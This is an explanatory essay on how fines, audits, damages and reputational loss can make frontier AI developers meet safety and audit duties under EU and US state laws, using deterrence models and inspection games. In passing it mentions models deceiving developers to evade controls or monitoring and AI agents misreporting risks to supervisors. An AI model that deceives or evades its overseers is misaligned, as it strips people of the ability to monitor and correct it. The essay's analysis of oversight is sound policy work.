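# Financial and reputational sanctions for making AI developers meet safety and audit requirements

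## Safety and audit duties of AI developers, and the sanctions behind them

A sanction is a cost that someone imposes on a company for breaking a duty. A regulator can fine the company, a court can make it pay the people it injured, an insurer can raise its premium, and customers can leave. Governments have relied on sanctions for decades to make banks, polluters and online platforms follow rules. They have only recently begun to apply them to the developers of the most capable AI models, and some of the duties that these sanctions enforce have not yet taken effect.

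This section covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. In California, New York and Illinois, a model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ elementary calculations. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of that, 10²⁵. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer can still argue to the European Commission that a model above that threshold poses no systemic risk. The three states impose their heaviest duties only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

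The leading companies are far past that mark. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate it takes in $500 million about every three days. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Both companies ran at a loss that quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million on operations, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion by its own adjusted measure. A fine based on turnover (a company's total yearly revenue) can therefore be large even when a fine based on profit would be zero.

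### The duties and where they bind

Developers must first write a safety framework that sets out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. The state laws list ten topics for the framework, including the capability levels at which the developer will treat a model as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned), and the risks of the company's own internal use. The California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, limits severe risks to foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful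 human oversight, or a model's escape from control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

A large developer must also comply with the framework it has published. This requirement gives the law much of its force because it turns the company's own promises into legal duties. The state laws let the developer choose its testing methods, but if its framework commits it to a certain safety test before release and it skips the test, it has broken the law. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.

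Developers must also report incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Illinois copied the New York rule. All three states define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts, even if it is only property damage. Developers must report an incident that has caused no harm only if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

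European law is more direct about testing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties are binding, but the details of how to meet them are in a voluntary code published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), with the industry in mind. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, though adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. Other developers have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose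 AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The dates matter, because in early December 2026 only two of the four regimes bind anyone.

| Place | When the duties bind | Deadline for incident reports | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | Test the model, under the voluntary Code |
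| California | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Developer discloses how far it used any |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Developer discloses how far it used any |
| Illinois | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Audit the developer's compliance every year |

In the European Union, developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For newer models, the European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to the model, require corrective measures and impose fines. New York's law took its final form when the governor signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

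### Disclosure and audit

Most of these duties require developers to disclose their practices to the public and the regulator. In California, a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must summarise for each new model the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but these provisions do not oblige it to hire any. A developer that used no outside evaluator could satisfy the reporting duty by disclosing that fact, provided its own framework had not promised outside evaluation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same wording and also imposes no audit duty.

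In a safety audit, someone independent of the developer examines whether the developer meets its safety duties. Cooley (2026) describes the move from disclosure to audit as requiring companies to demonstrate that their processes work as intended, rather than only document how they manage risk. It compares this change with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of online platforms. Illinois is the only American state to have made this change for AI, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

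The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to retain a third-party auditor each year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The final report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy,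 and send the redacted copy to the state.

The statute limits the audit to compliance with the section on frameworks, which also contains the duty to publish model reports and the ban on materially false statements about risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection fall under other sections, so an auditor could complete the required work without checking whether the developer had reported every incident on time. The auditor also does not have to test a model. The audit measures companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, so a developer with a thin framework and good records might well pass.

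The European Code has roughly the opposite design. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model itself, in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer shows, with benchmark scores and an analysis of possible harms, that the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The second applies if the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code relies on signatories to assess whether they follow their own frameworks. They do this at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think their adherence has slipped, and record any lapses and the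 reasons for them.

An outsider examines the model in Europe and the company's conduct in Illinois, and neither regime requires both. This difference affects when a developer can be sanctioned. If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer ignored its framework, the attorney general can take that violation to court. When a European evaluator finds a dangerous capability, the developer breaches a duty only if it then fails to deal with the risk.

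DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a discussion draft that would have the federal government license independent organisations to audit large developers, and that Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. Illinois, like the other two states, lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard includes audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

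### Why a developer might not comply unprompted

Developers took some safety measures before any law required them. The California legislature found that the major companies had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A developer has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, since its customers and staff would not easily forgive one, but it also has reasons to do less safety work than it should.

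Testing takes time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $5.2 billion per four weeks. If holding back a new model for that long cost the company 2% of that revenue, it would lose roughly $100 million. The 2% is only an illustration, and a developer can run many tests while it prepares the rest of the launch. Still, a safety team that asks for another month is asking the company to risk losing a sum of that order.

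Suppose two AI developers each have a model ready to release. If both spend a month on testing, neither gains an advantage. If only one tests, it may permanently lose customers to the other. Each can therefore gain by releasing early whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that both waited. A sanction that applies to both can change this, because a developer has less to lose by waiting when it expects its rival to be penalized for releasing early.

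Finally, much of the possible harm would fall on third parties, who neither buy from the company nor invest in it. A patient in a hospital shut down by a cyberattack cannot respond by cancelling a subscription, which limits what market pressure alone can do. The New York and Illinois laws reflect this by excluding falls in share value from the $1 billion damage threshold. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker warned that a few companies could otherwise "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

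### The kinds of sanction

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Regulator, or a court at an attorney general's request | Either; a breach is enough |
| Order against a product (restriction, withdrawal or recall) | Regulator or court | Before harm, or to stop it spreading |
| Penalty on an executive | Regulator, court or the company's own board | Mostly after |
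| Damages | Court, in a suit by injured people | After |
| Insurance terms (premium, exclusions, conditions of cover) | Insurer | Before; an insurer may tighten them after a claim |
| Loss of reputation | Customers, investors, staff and business partners | After news of a breach or of harm |

The new state laws rely on fines more than on any other sanction. These are civil penalties, so a court can impose them without a criminal conviction, and no one has to have been hurt. All three states cap them at $1 million for a first violation. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misstates its compliance, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, the attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to have the audit done.

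Damages work differently because someone must have been harmed. The new laws in New York and Illinois don't give injured people a right to sue for a breach, but both leave existing remedies in place, so a claim would have to rest on ordinary tort law. For harm on the scale these statutes describe, compensation is a poor substitute for prevention, and the developer may not have the money. Damages are useful mainly because the prospect of paying them affects the developer's decisions beforehand.

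Audits can trigger several of these sanctions before a model has injured anyone. Once Illinois developers have to publish their auditors' findings, a bad report could lead the attorney general to sue, an insurer to raise its premium, and large customers to reconsider buying from the developer.

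## How large a penalty must be to change a developer's decision

A developer that is thinking of skipping a safety test can compare what it would gain with what it would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Economists use this comparison to work out how large a penalty has to be. It leaves out a lot, including engineers who would refuse to skip the test however much the company stood to gain. But if a penalty is too small to deter even a company that cares only about money, then companies that comply are doing so for some other reason.

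### The compliance condition

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time and resources. Suppose the offence earns Y, and a court convicts the offender with probability p and imposes a punishment equivalent to losing f. Becker wrote the expected utility as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is risk neutral, and so cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies to Y − pf. The offence is worth committing if Y − pf is more than the person could earn lawfully.

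An AI developer that breaks a safety duty can lose money in several ways, so the punishment has several parts. The developer complies when

p × (F + L + R) ≥ g

Here p is the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the violation and the developer is punished. F is the fine, and L is the damages the developer pays to people it has harmed. R is the reputational loss, which is how much the company's value falls, beyond its fines, damages and clean-up costs, because others now deal with it on worse terms. g is the gain from not complying. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

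*Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs*, an outline for a study of polluting companies, adds up legal and reputational penalties in the same way. It concludes that legal penalties must be larger when the market penalty for a violation is small.

The developer's gain from skipping the test and releasing early is the extra revenue, minus the cost of serving the extra customers, plus whatever it saves by not running the test. Only the developer knows these numbers, and even its own estimate of how many customers it would lose from a month's delay is partly guesswork.

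### A worked example

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The three American state laws allow a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue at that rate. European fines can reach 3% of yearly turnover, which is about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size.

Four quarters like that one would bring in $68 billion, though a growing company's revenue for its last full year would be lower. Suppose a developer of this size could gain $500 million by skipping a test, an assumed figure equal to about a tenth of its revenue over four weeks. A 3% fine would be $2.04 billion. It would deter the developer only if the probability of detection were at least about 25%, which would make the expected fine $510 million.

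The table shows the smallest fine that would outweigh the $500 million gain if the developer had nothing else to lose.

| Detection probability | Smallest fine that deters | Share of yearly turnover | Days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.5 billion | 0.7% | 3 |
| 50% | $1 billion | 1.5% | 5 |
| 25% | $2 billion | 2.9% | 11 |
| 10% | $5 billion | 7.4% | 27 |
| 5% | $10 billion | 15% | 54 |
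| 1% | $50 billion | 74% | 268 |

A $1 million fine for a single violation would not deter a developer that gains $500 million by breaking the rules, even if it were certain to pay. The state would have to prove 500 separate violations to cancel the gain, or 5,000 if it had only a one-in-ten chance of catching the developer.

Damages and loss of reputation can make up some of the shortfall, but these losses are not all equally likely. A newspaper, for example, can damage a company's reputation without any legal finding. Multiplying each loss by its own probability and adding the results gives a more accurate expected penalty. For instance, a 10% chance of the $2.04 billion fine contributes $204 million, and a 1% chance of a $10 billion damages award contributes another $100 million. The remaining $196 million would have to come from loss of reputation, which would require a 10% chance of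 losing about $2 billion in company value.

### More detection or larger fines

A 25% chance of a $2 billion fine and a 1% chance of a $50 billion fine have the same expected cost to a developer. Becker pointed out that the second costs society less, because catching offenders requires investigators and courts, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. If offenders were risk neutral, a government could therefore save money by catching very few and fining them enormous amounts.

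An AI developer that cannot pay a $50 billion fine will not be deterred by the part it cannot pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The law also caps fines. The evidence available to Becker, from studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, usually showed that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In Becker's model, this means that the offenders liked taking risks. Studies of crimes such as burglary and robbery are weak evidence about how a company's board would behave.

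Mistakes are another reason not to rely on rare, huge fines. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants who can either earn a qualification or fake their information. In its example, earning a credential costs a loan applicant 0.6, faking a report of their assets costs 0.2, and being caught costs a further 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

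Applicants in this model respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, as in Becker's risk-neutral case. But audits sometimes flag honest applicants, who then receive the full penalty. A lender that does not bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti present this as a version of a trade-off they name after Becker and the law enforcement scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell.

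False accusations also weaken deterrence directly. Suppose a regulator fines 25% of the developers that skip a test, but also wrongly fines 5% of those that run it. Running the test lowers a developer's chance of being fined by only 20 percentage points. At $2.04 billion per fine, that reduction saves the developer an expected $408 million, less than the $500 million it gains by skipping.

### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

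A regulator could base the fine on the harm that a violation causes instead of on the developer's gain. Becker wrote that a government that only wants to stop offences can make the punishment exceed the gain, while one that wants the punishment to fit the crime can make it equal the harm to everyone else. In both cases he assumed that the probability of detection was close to 100%. When that probability, p, is lower, a fine based on the gain g must be at least g/p, and a fine based on the harm h should be h/p, so that the developer pays h on average.

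These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose that skipping the test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage to third parties. The expected harm is $100 million, so with a 10% chance of detection, the harm-based fine is $1 billion. The developer skips the test because it expects to gain $500 million and pay $100 million in fines. If skipping adds a 1-in-100 chance of disaster instead, the expected harm is $1 billion and the fine is $10 billion, so the developer runs the test. The gain-based fine is $5 billion in both cases, and the developer runs the test in both.

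A fine based on the harm lets a developer skip tests that cost more than the harm they prevent. If a test costs $500 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm, society is better off without it, and the developer can pay the fine instead. A fine that removes the gain from skipping the test would force the developer to run it anyway. But a harm-based fine is only as accurate as the estimate of the harm. In the example, the right decision changes when the added risk passes 1 in 200, and I doubt that anyone can currently tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk for a model that has not been tested.

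A regulator could also make the developer hand over its profits from the violation, which lawyers call disgorgement. On its own this is a weak deterrent, because a developer that keeps the $500 million if undetected and returns it if caught still expects to profit unless detection is certain. Disgorgement is more useful when added to a fine. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) study AI trading agents that might misreport their risks to a supervising agent. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to produce, misreporting is no longer profitable once p × (V + L) ≥ V, where p is the probability of detection, V is the gain that a caught agent forfeits, and L is the further loss it suffers. With a gain of $500 million and a fine of $2.04 billion, adding disgorgement lowers the detection probability needed from about 25% to about 20%.

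### Delay and growth

The developer gets its $500 million soon after release, but investigations and appeals can delay the fine for years. A delayed fine costs the developer less in today's money because it can invest the money in the meantime. At a 15% yearly return, a $2.04 billion fine due in four years is equivalent to about $1.17 billion now. For the expected fine to match the $500 million gain, the detection probability would then have to be about 43% instead of 25%. The four years and the 15% are illustrative, but a fast-growing company that is short of cash may well discount future payments at a higher rate.

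*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) summarises psychological research on individuals as showing that punishment reduces a behaviour most when it is certain and immediate. It also reports that people get used to a constant punishment, so its effect tends to fade.

Growth can offset the delay, depending on which year's turnover the law uses. Suppose the developer's turnover doubles over the four years. If the regulator calculates the fine from turnover just before its decision, the fine doubles to $4.08 billion, which is worth about $2.33 billion at the time of the violation. A detection probability of about 21% is then enough to deter the violation. The delay doesn't weaken a fine calculated this way if turnover grows at least as fast as the company's discount rate. If the regulator instead uses turnover from the year of the violation, the fine stays at $2.04 billion and growth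 doesn't offset the delay.

The gain from releasing a month early probably grows with the company, since a bigger developer has more sales at stake each month. A percentage fine also grows with the company, but a fixed fine of $1 million would shrink from eight minutes of revenue to four if turnover doubled.

### Competition

The gain from skipping a test also depends on whether rivals run it, since a developer that is the only one to test may lose customers for good. Suppose that skipping is worth $500 million to a developer if its rival tests and $1.5 billion if its rival does not. For a 3% fine to deter skipping, the probability of detection would have to be about 25% in the first case and about 74% in the second.

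Between those two values, the outcome depends on what each developer expects its rival to do. At a detection probability of 40%, the expected penalty is $816 million. A developer will test if it expects its rival to test, because $816 million is more than $500 million, but will skip testing if it expects its rival to skip, because $816 million is less than $1.5 billion. The same law could therefore lead every developer to comply or none. To rule out universal non-compliance at this detection probability, the fine would have to be $3.75 billion, or about 5.5% of turnover. A smaller fine might be enough if the regulator could convince each developer that it would also catch the others.

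Competition could also have the opposite effect. Gneezy and Rustichini note that when a penalty drives some offenders out of a crime, it can raise the returns for those who remain. A developer that skips its tests while everyone else is testing might have the only new model on the market for a month. If skipping alone were worth $1.5 billion and skipping alongside a rival were worth only $500 million, the $816 million expected penalty would deter one of the two developers but not both. Which pattern fits the AI industry depends largely on how easily customers switch back once the slower developer releases its model.

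### Caps that treat small and grave violations alike

A capped fine can't deter a violation that is profitable enough, however dangerous the violation is. With a 10% chance of detection, a maximum fine of 3% of turnover deters our example developer only from violations worth less than $204 million.

A low cap causes a further problem when even minor violations draw the maximum fine. Suppose a developer would pay $1 million for publishing a document late and $1 million for skipping every test in its safety framework. Once it has decided to break the law, the fine gives it no reason to choose the smaller violation. Regulators can avoid this by saving the largest fines for the worst conduct, but a $1 million cap leaves them little room to do so.

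The same arithmetic applies when a developer has violated its framework and must report on its own compliance. If it tells the truth, it pays $1 million for certain. If it lies, it pays nothing unless the state finds out, in which case it pays $1 million for the violation and another $1 million for the false statement. Lying is cheaper on average when the probability of detection is below 50%. If the fine for the false statement were $9 million, lying would be cheaper only when that probability was below 10%. Laws that depend on companies' own reports therefore need to punish a false report much more heavily than the violation it hides.

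### When a fine works like a price

All of this assumes that a fine adds a cost and changes nothing else. Gneezy and Rustichini tested that assumption at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. The other four centres did not fine parents. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers counted for another four weeks.

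| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after the fine was removed. The compliance condition can explain why the fine failed to stop parents from coming late. They were certain to be caught, but the fine was only 10 shekels, while a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The condition does not explain why more parents came late than before the fine.

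Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data do not show which is right. One is that the fine gave parents information. The contract had not specified a penalty for lateness, and parents might have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. From the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. The other explanation is that the fine led parents to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than a favour they should not abuse. In a separate experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid students a flat fee to answer questions from an IQ test. Students promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

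Either explanation could apply to a small fine on an AI developer. Before a law exists, a company that cuts corners on safety might fear an unpredictable reaction, such as a hostile legislature or a ruinous lawsuit, and a $1 million maximum fine could reassure it. Engineers who regard a test as an obligation might also find it harder to insist on one if the company can budget for the fine. These are guesses, since the experiment involved parents and tiny sums. A developer that breaks a state law also faces damages and loss of reputation, so it has less reason than the parents did to think the fine is the worst that can happen.

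The result may not be general either. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. In their initial results, fines reduced how late people expected to be, and the researchers did not find the shift in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. Answers about an imagined situation are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a single experiment. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They mention that many American day-care centres charge a large fee that rises with the length of the delay, and that parents there seem to be late less often.

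The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in a 1984 article, "Prices and Sanctions", summarised in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a review in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*. A price is money paid for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. The cost of a priced activity rises gradually as people do more of it, but the cost of a forbidden one jumps as soon as they cross the legal line. If the jump is large, most people stay well away from the line, so they respond little to moderate changes in the penalty and much more to changes in where the line is. The philosopher Mark Migotti, in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* (2015), also rejects the argument that penalties and prices, because both attach costs to actions, are equivalent in practice.

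On Cooter's account, a law that bans skipping a test but fines violators only $1 million is a sanction in name only, because the jump in cost is too small to matter to a company that gains $500 million by skipping it. Raising the fine above g/p would make the jump large enough. Cooter also observed that sanctions, unlike prices, usually depend on the offender's state of mind. A regulator can follow that pattern by fining deliberate or repeated violations more heavily than careless ones. It can also order a developer that has paid the fine to run the test anyway, so that the payment does not buy permission to skip it.

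Cooter proposed a rule for choosing between a price and a sanction. Officials should use a price when they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of the activity is best, and a sanction when they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm. AI regulators are mostly in the second position, because they can hold a developer to the tests it promised to run but have no reliable way to put a dollar figure on the harm from skipping one. This favours setting the penalty high enough to remove the developer's gain from skipping a test, rather than trying to match the harm.

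## How violations are detected

In the worked example of the last section, a fine of 3% of turnover deters a developer from skipping a test only if the chance of detection is at least 25%. Nobody knows the real figure for AI developers, because the laws are too new. The nearest evidence comes from company fraud. A 2010 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It attributed about 7% of detections to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about 10% to auditors, 17% to employees and 13% to the press. In later work, the three estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They based this estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which brought its former clients under unusual scrutiny and exposed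 frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

Auditors and outside watchdogs could both catch an AI developer's violations, but they see different evidence. An auditor with access to internal records can find out that a test never took place. Outside watchdogs see only published documents, which they can compare with the developer's promises, as the Midas Project has done with OpenAI. They may notice a missing report but will rarely be able to tell that a published result is false.

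Regulators can detect violations by requesting information from developers. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, even if the developer has broken no other rule. These fines help because a developer cannot hide a refusal. A developer with only a 10% chance of being caught skipping a test is certain to be caught if it refuses to hand over the results. It can still lie, but its staff would then have to maintain the lie.

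The regulator learns from incident reports only what the company decides to report. California usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses imminent danger to the public. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* points out that only the attorney general can enforce the state's law, and that the office must also spend time on consumer protection, antitrust and civil rights cases. Detecting a violation does not increase the expected fine if the attorney general never brings the case.

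### How much repeated audits find

Auditors usually check a sample. Suppose a company has n safety controls, such as a required test or a limit on who can copy model weights, and one of them is deficient. The auditor picks m of the n controls at random and, if the deficient one is among them, notices the problem with probability d. One audit therefore finds it with probability d × m/n. Over c audits, the probability that at least one finds it is

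1 − (1 − dm/n)^c

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of 20 controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in those it checks. One audit therefore finds a given deficiency with probability 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32. The probability that at least one of three audits finds it is 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.686. It would take eight annual audits to raise that probability above 95%.

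In this example, a single audit gives a detection probability above the 25% that the 3% fine requires, but only if every finding leads to the full fine. If half of them do, the probability is 16% after one audit and 34% after three, by which time the developer has had the use of the money for three years.

The formula also assumes that each audit is independent of the earlier ones. If the auditor checks the same eight controls every year, it will never find a deficiency in the other twelve. And if the 20% of deficiencies that the auditor misses (1 − d) are of a kind that its methods can't detect, three audits would find a given deficiency with probability 0.63 instead of 0.69, and no number of audits would raise that above 0.8. This could well matter for AI, where the state laws leave testing methods to the developer and few auditors have much experience.

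A company with several deficient controls is easier to catch. If three of the twenty are deficient, a single audit has about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that regulators should improve the detection rate and choose samples better, rather than add auditors. The formula alone doesn't favour either approach, since checking ten controls instead of eight raises the chance of detection to 40%, the same as catching every deficiency in the eight. Their argument is based on cost, because automated checks can raise the detection rate cheaply, and an auditor who looks first where deficiencies are likely is more likely to find them than one who samples at random.

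### The inspection game

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor inspects at a fixed rate. Real auditors and regulators decide how closely to look, and sensible ones look less closely at companies they expect to comply. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a simple version of this situation, called the inspection game. The company gains g from a violation and pays a fine F if the auditor inspects. An inspection costs the auditor k, and finding a violation earns it a reward r, in money or professional credit. The fine exceeds the gain, and the reward exceeds the cost of inspecting.

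| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company: g − F. Auditor: r − k | Company: g. Auditor: 0 |
| Company complies | Company: 0. Auditor: −k | Company: 0. Auditor: 0 |

If the auditor always inspects, the company complies. The auditor then has no reason to inspect, so it stops, the company starts violating, and the auditor starts inspecting again. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium.

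Let q be the probability that the auditor inspects and v the probability that the company violates. Violating earns the company g − qF on average and complying earns it nothing, so it is indifferent between the two when q = g/F. Inspecting earns the auditor vr − k on average, so the auditor is indifferent about inspecting when v = k/r. These are the only values at which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

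In this model, a larger fine reduces how often the auditor inspects but doesn't change how often the company violates the rules. If the company gains $500 million from a violation and the fine is $2.04 billion, the auditor inspects 24.5% of the time. If an inspection costs the auditor $2 million and a finding is worth $20 million to it, the company violates the rules 10% of the time. Doubling the fine to $4.08 billion lowers the inspection rate to about 12% and leaves the violation rate at 10%.

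The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for a more general set of payoffs, using a driver who is tempted to speed and police who may not be on the road. He was criticizing the approach to crime that Becker founded, which treats the chance of being caught as independent of what offenders do, although police go where they expect offenders. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island until he found a footprint. He accepted that a larger penalty may well reduce violations at first, but in his model the police then notice the improvement and relax, and violations return to their old level. Rewarding people for obeying the law has no lasting effect on violations in the model either.

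Violations do fall when inspections cost the auditor less or findings are worth more to it. If an inspection cost $1 million instead of $2 million, the company would violate 5% of the time instead of 10%, and doubling the value of a finding would have the same effect. Penalizing the auditor for false alarms raises the violation rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to training AI models, with one model solving problems and another auditing its answers. In the paper's equilibrium, the rate of bad answers is (k + e)/(r + e), where k is the cost of an inspection, r is the value of a finding, and e is what the auditor loses by flagging a good answer. If e were $5 million in the example above, perhaps because investigating an innocent company causes political trouble, the violation rate would rise from 10% to 28%. Agarwal and colleagues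 got around this problem by adjusting both models' rewards throughout training, and reduced false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%, but a legislature can't revise its fines that often.

### Do people play this way?

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect and earn 10 for catching a thief. Participants played 15 rounds with a fine of 6 points and 15 with a fine of 25, in an order that differed between groups. According to the theory, the larger fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

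The fine reduced inspections by less than the theory predicted, and it reduced theft by more than it reduced inspections. Rauhut and Junker used computer simulations to look for an explanation. They concluded that punishment deters because people are not fully rational and can only partly think through what their opponent will do.

It is unclear how much this should reassure a regulator. The participants played for a few euros and learned the result of each round only for the people they had met. A developer with a legal department may track a regulator's habits more closely, and so behave more as the theory predicts. The legislature fixes the regulator's budget in advance, and the regulator probably doesn't recalculate its inspection rate whenever a fine changes. Tsebelis's result also depends on the form of his game. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990),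 William Bianco objected that Tsebelis should have modelled a repeated game instead of a single encounter.

### Committing to inspect

A better way out of the paradox is for the auditor to announce its inspection rate first and stick to it. If it commits to inspecting 25% of the time, slightly above the 24.5% at which the company is indifferent between complying and violating, the company does best by always complying. A larger fine then helps, because the auditor can commit to a lower rate and get the same compliance for less money. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for an agency that checks claims from many applicants, each of whom may lie. When the agency commits to its audit policy in advance, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never makes it worse off, even if the applicants settle on the pattern of lying that is worst for the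 agency.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, use the term "leadership" for an auditor's commitment to inspect. Keeping that commitment takes discipline, because the auditor keeps paying for inspections that find nothing, and someone will eventually propose to save the money. A law can take the decision away from the auditor. Illinois requires an audit every year whether or not anyone suspects the developer, so the number of audits can't fall when the state raises its fines, though the auditor can still put less effort into each one.

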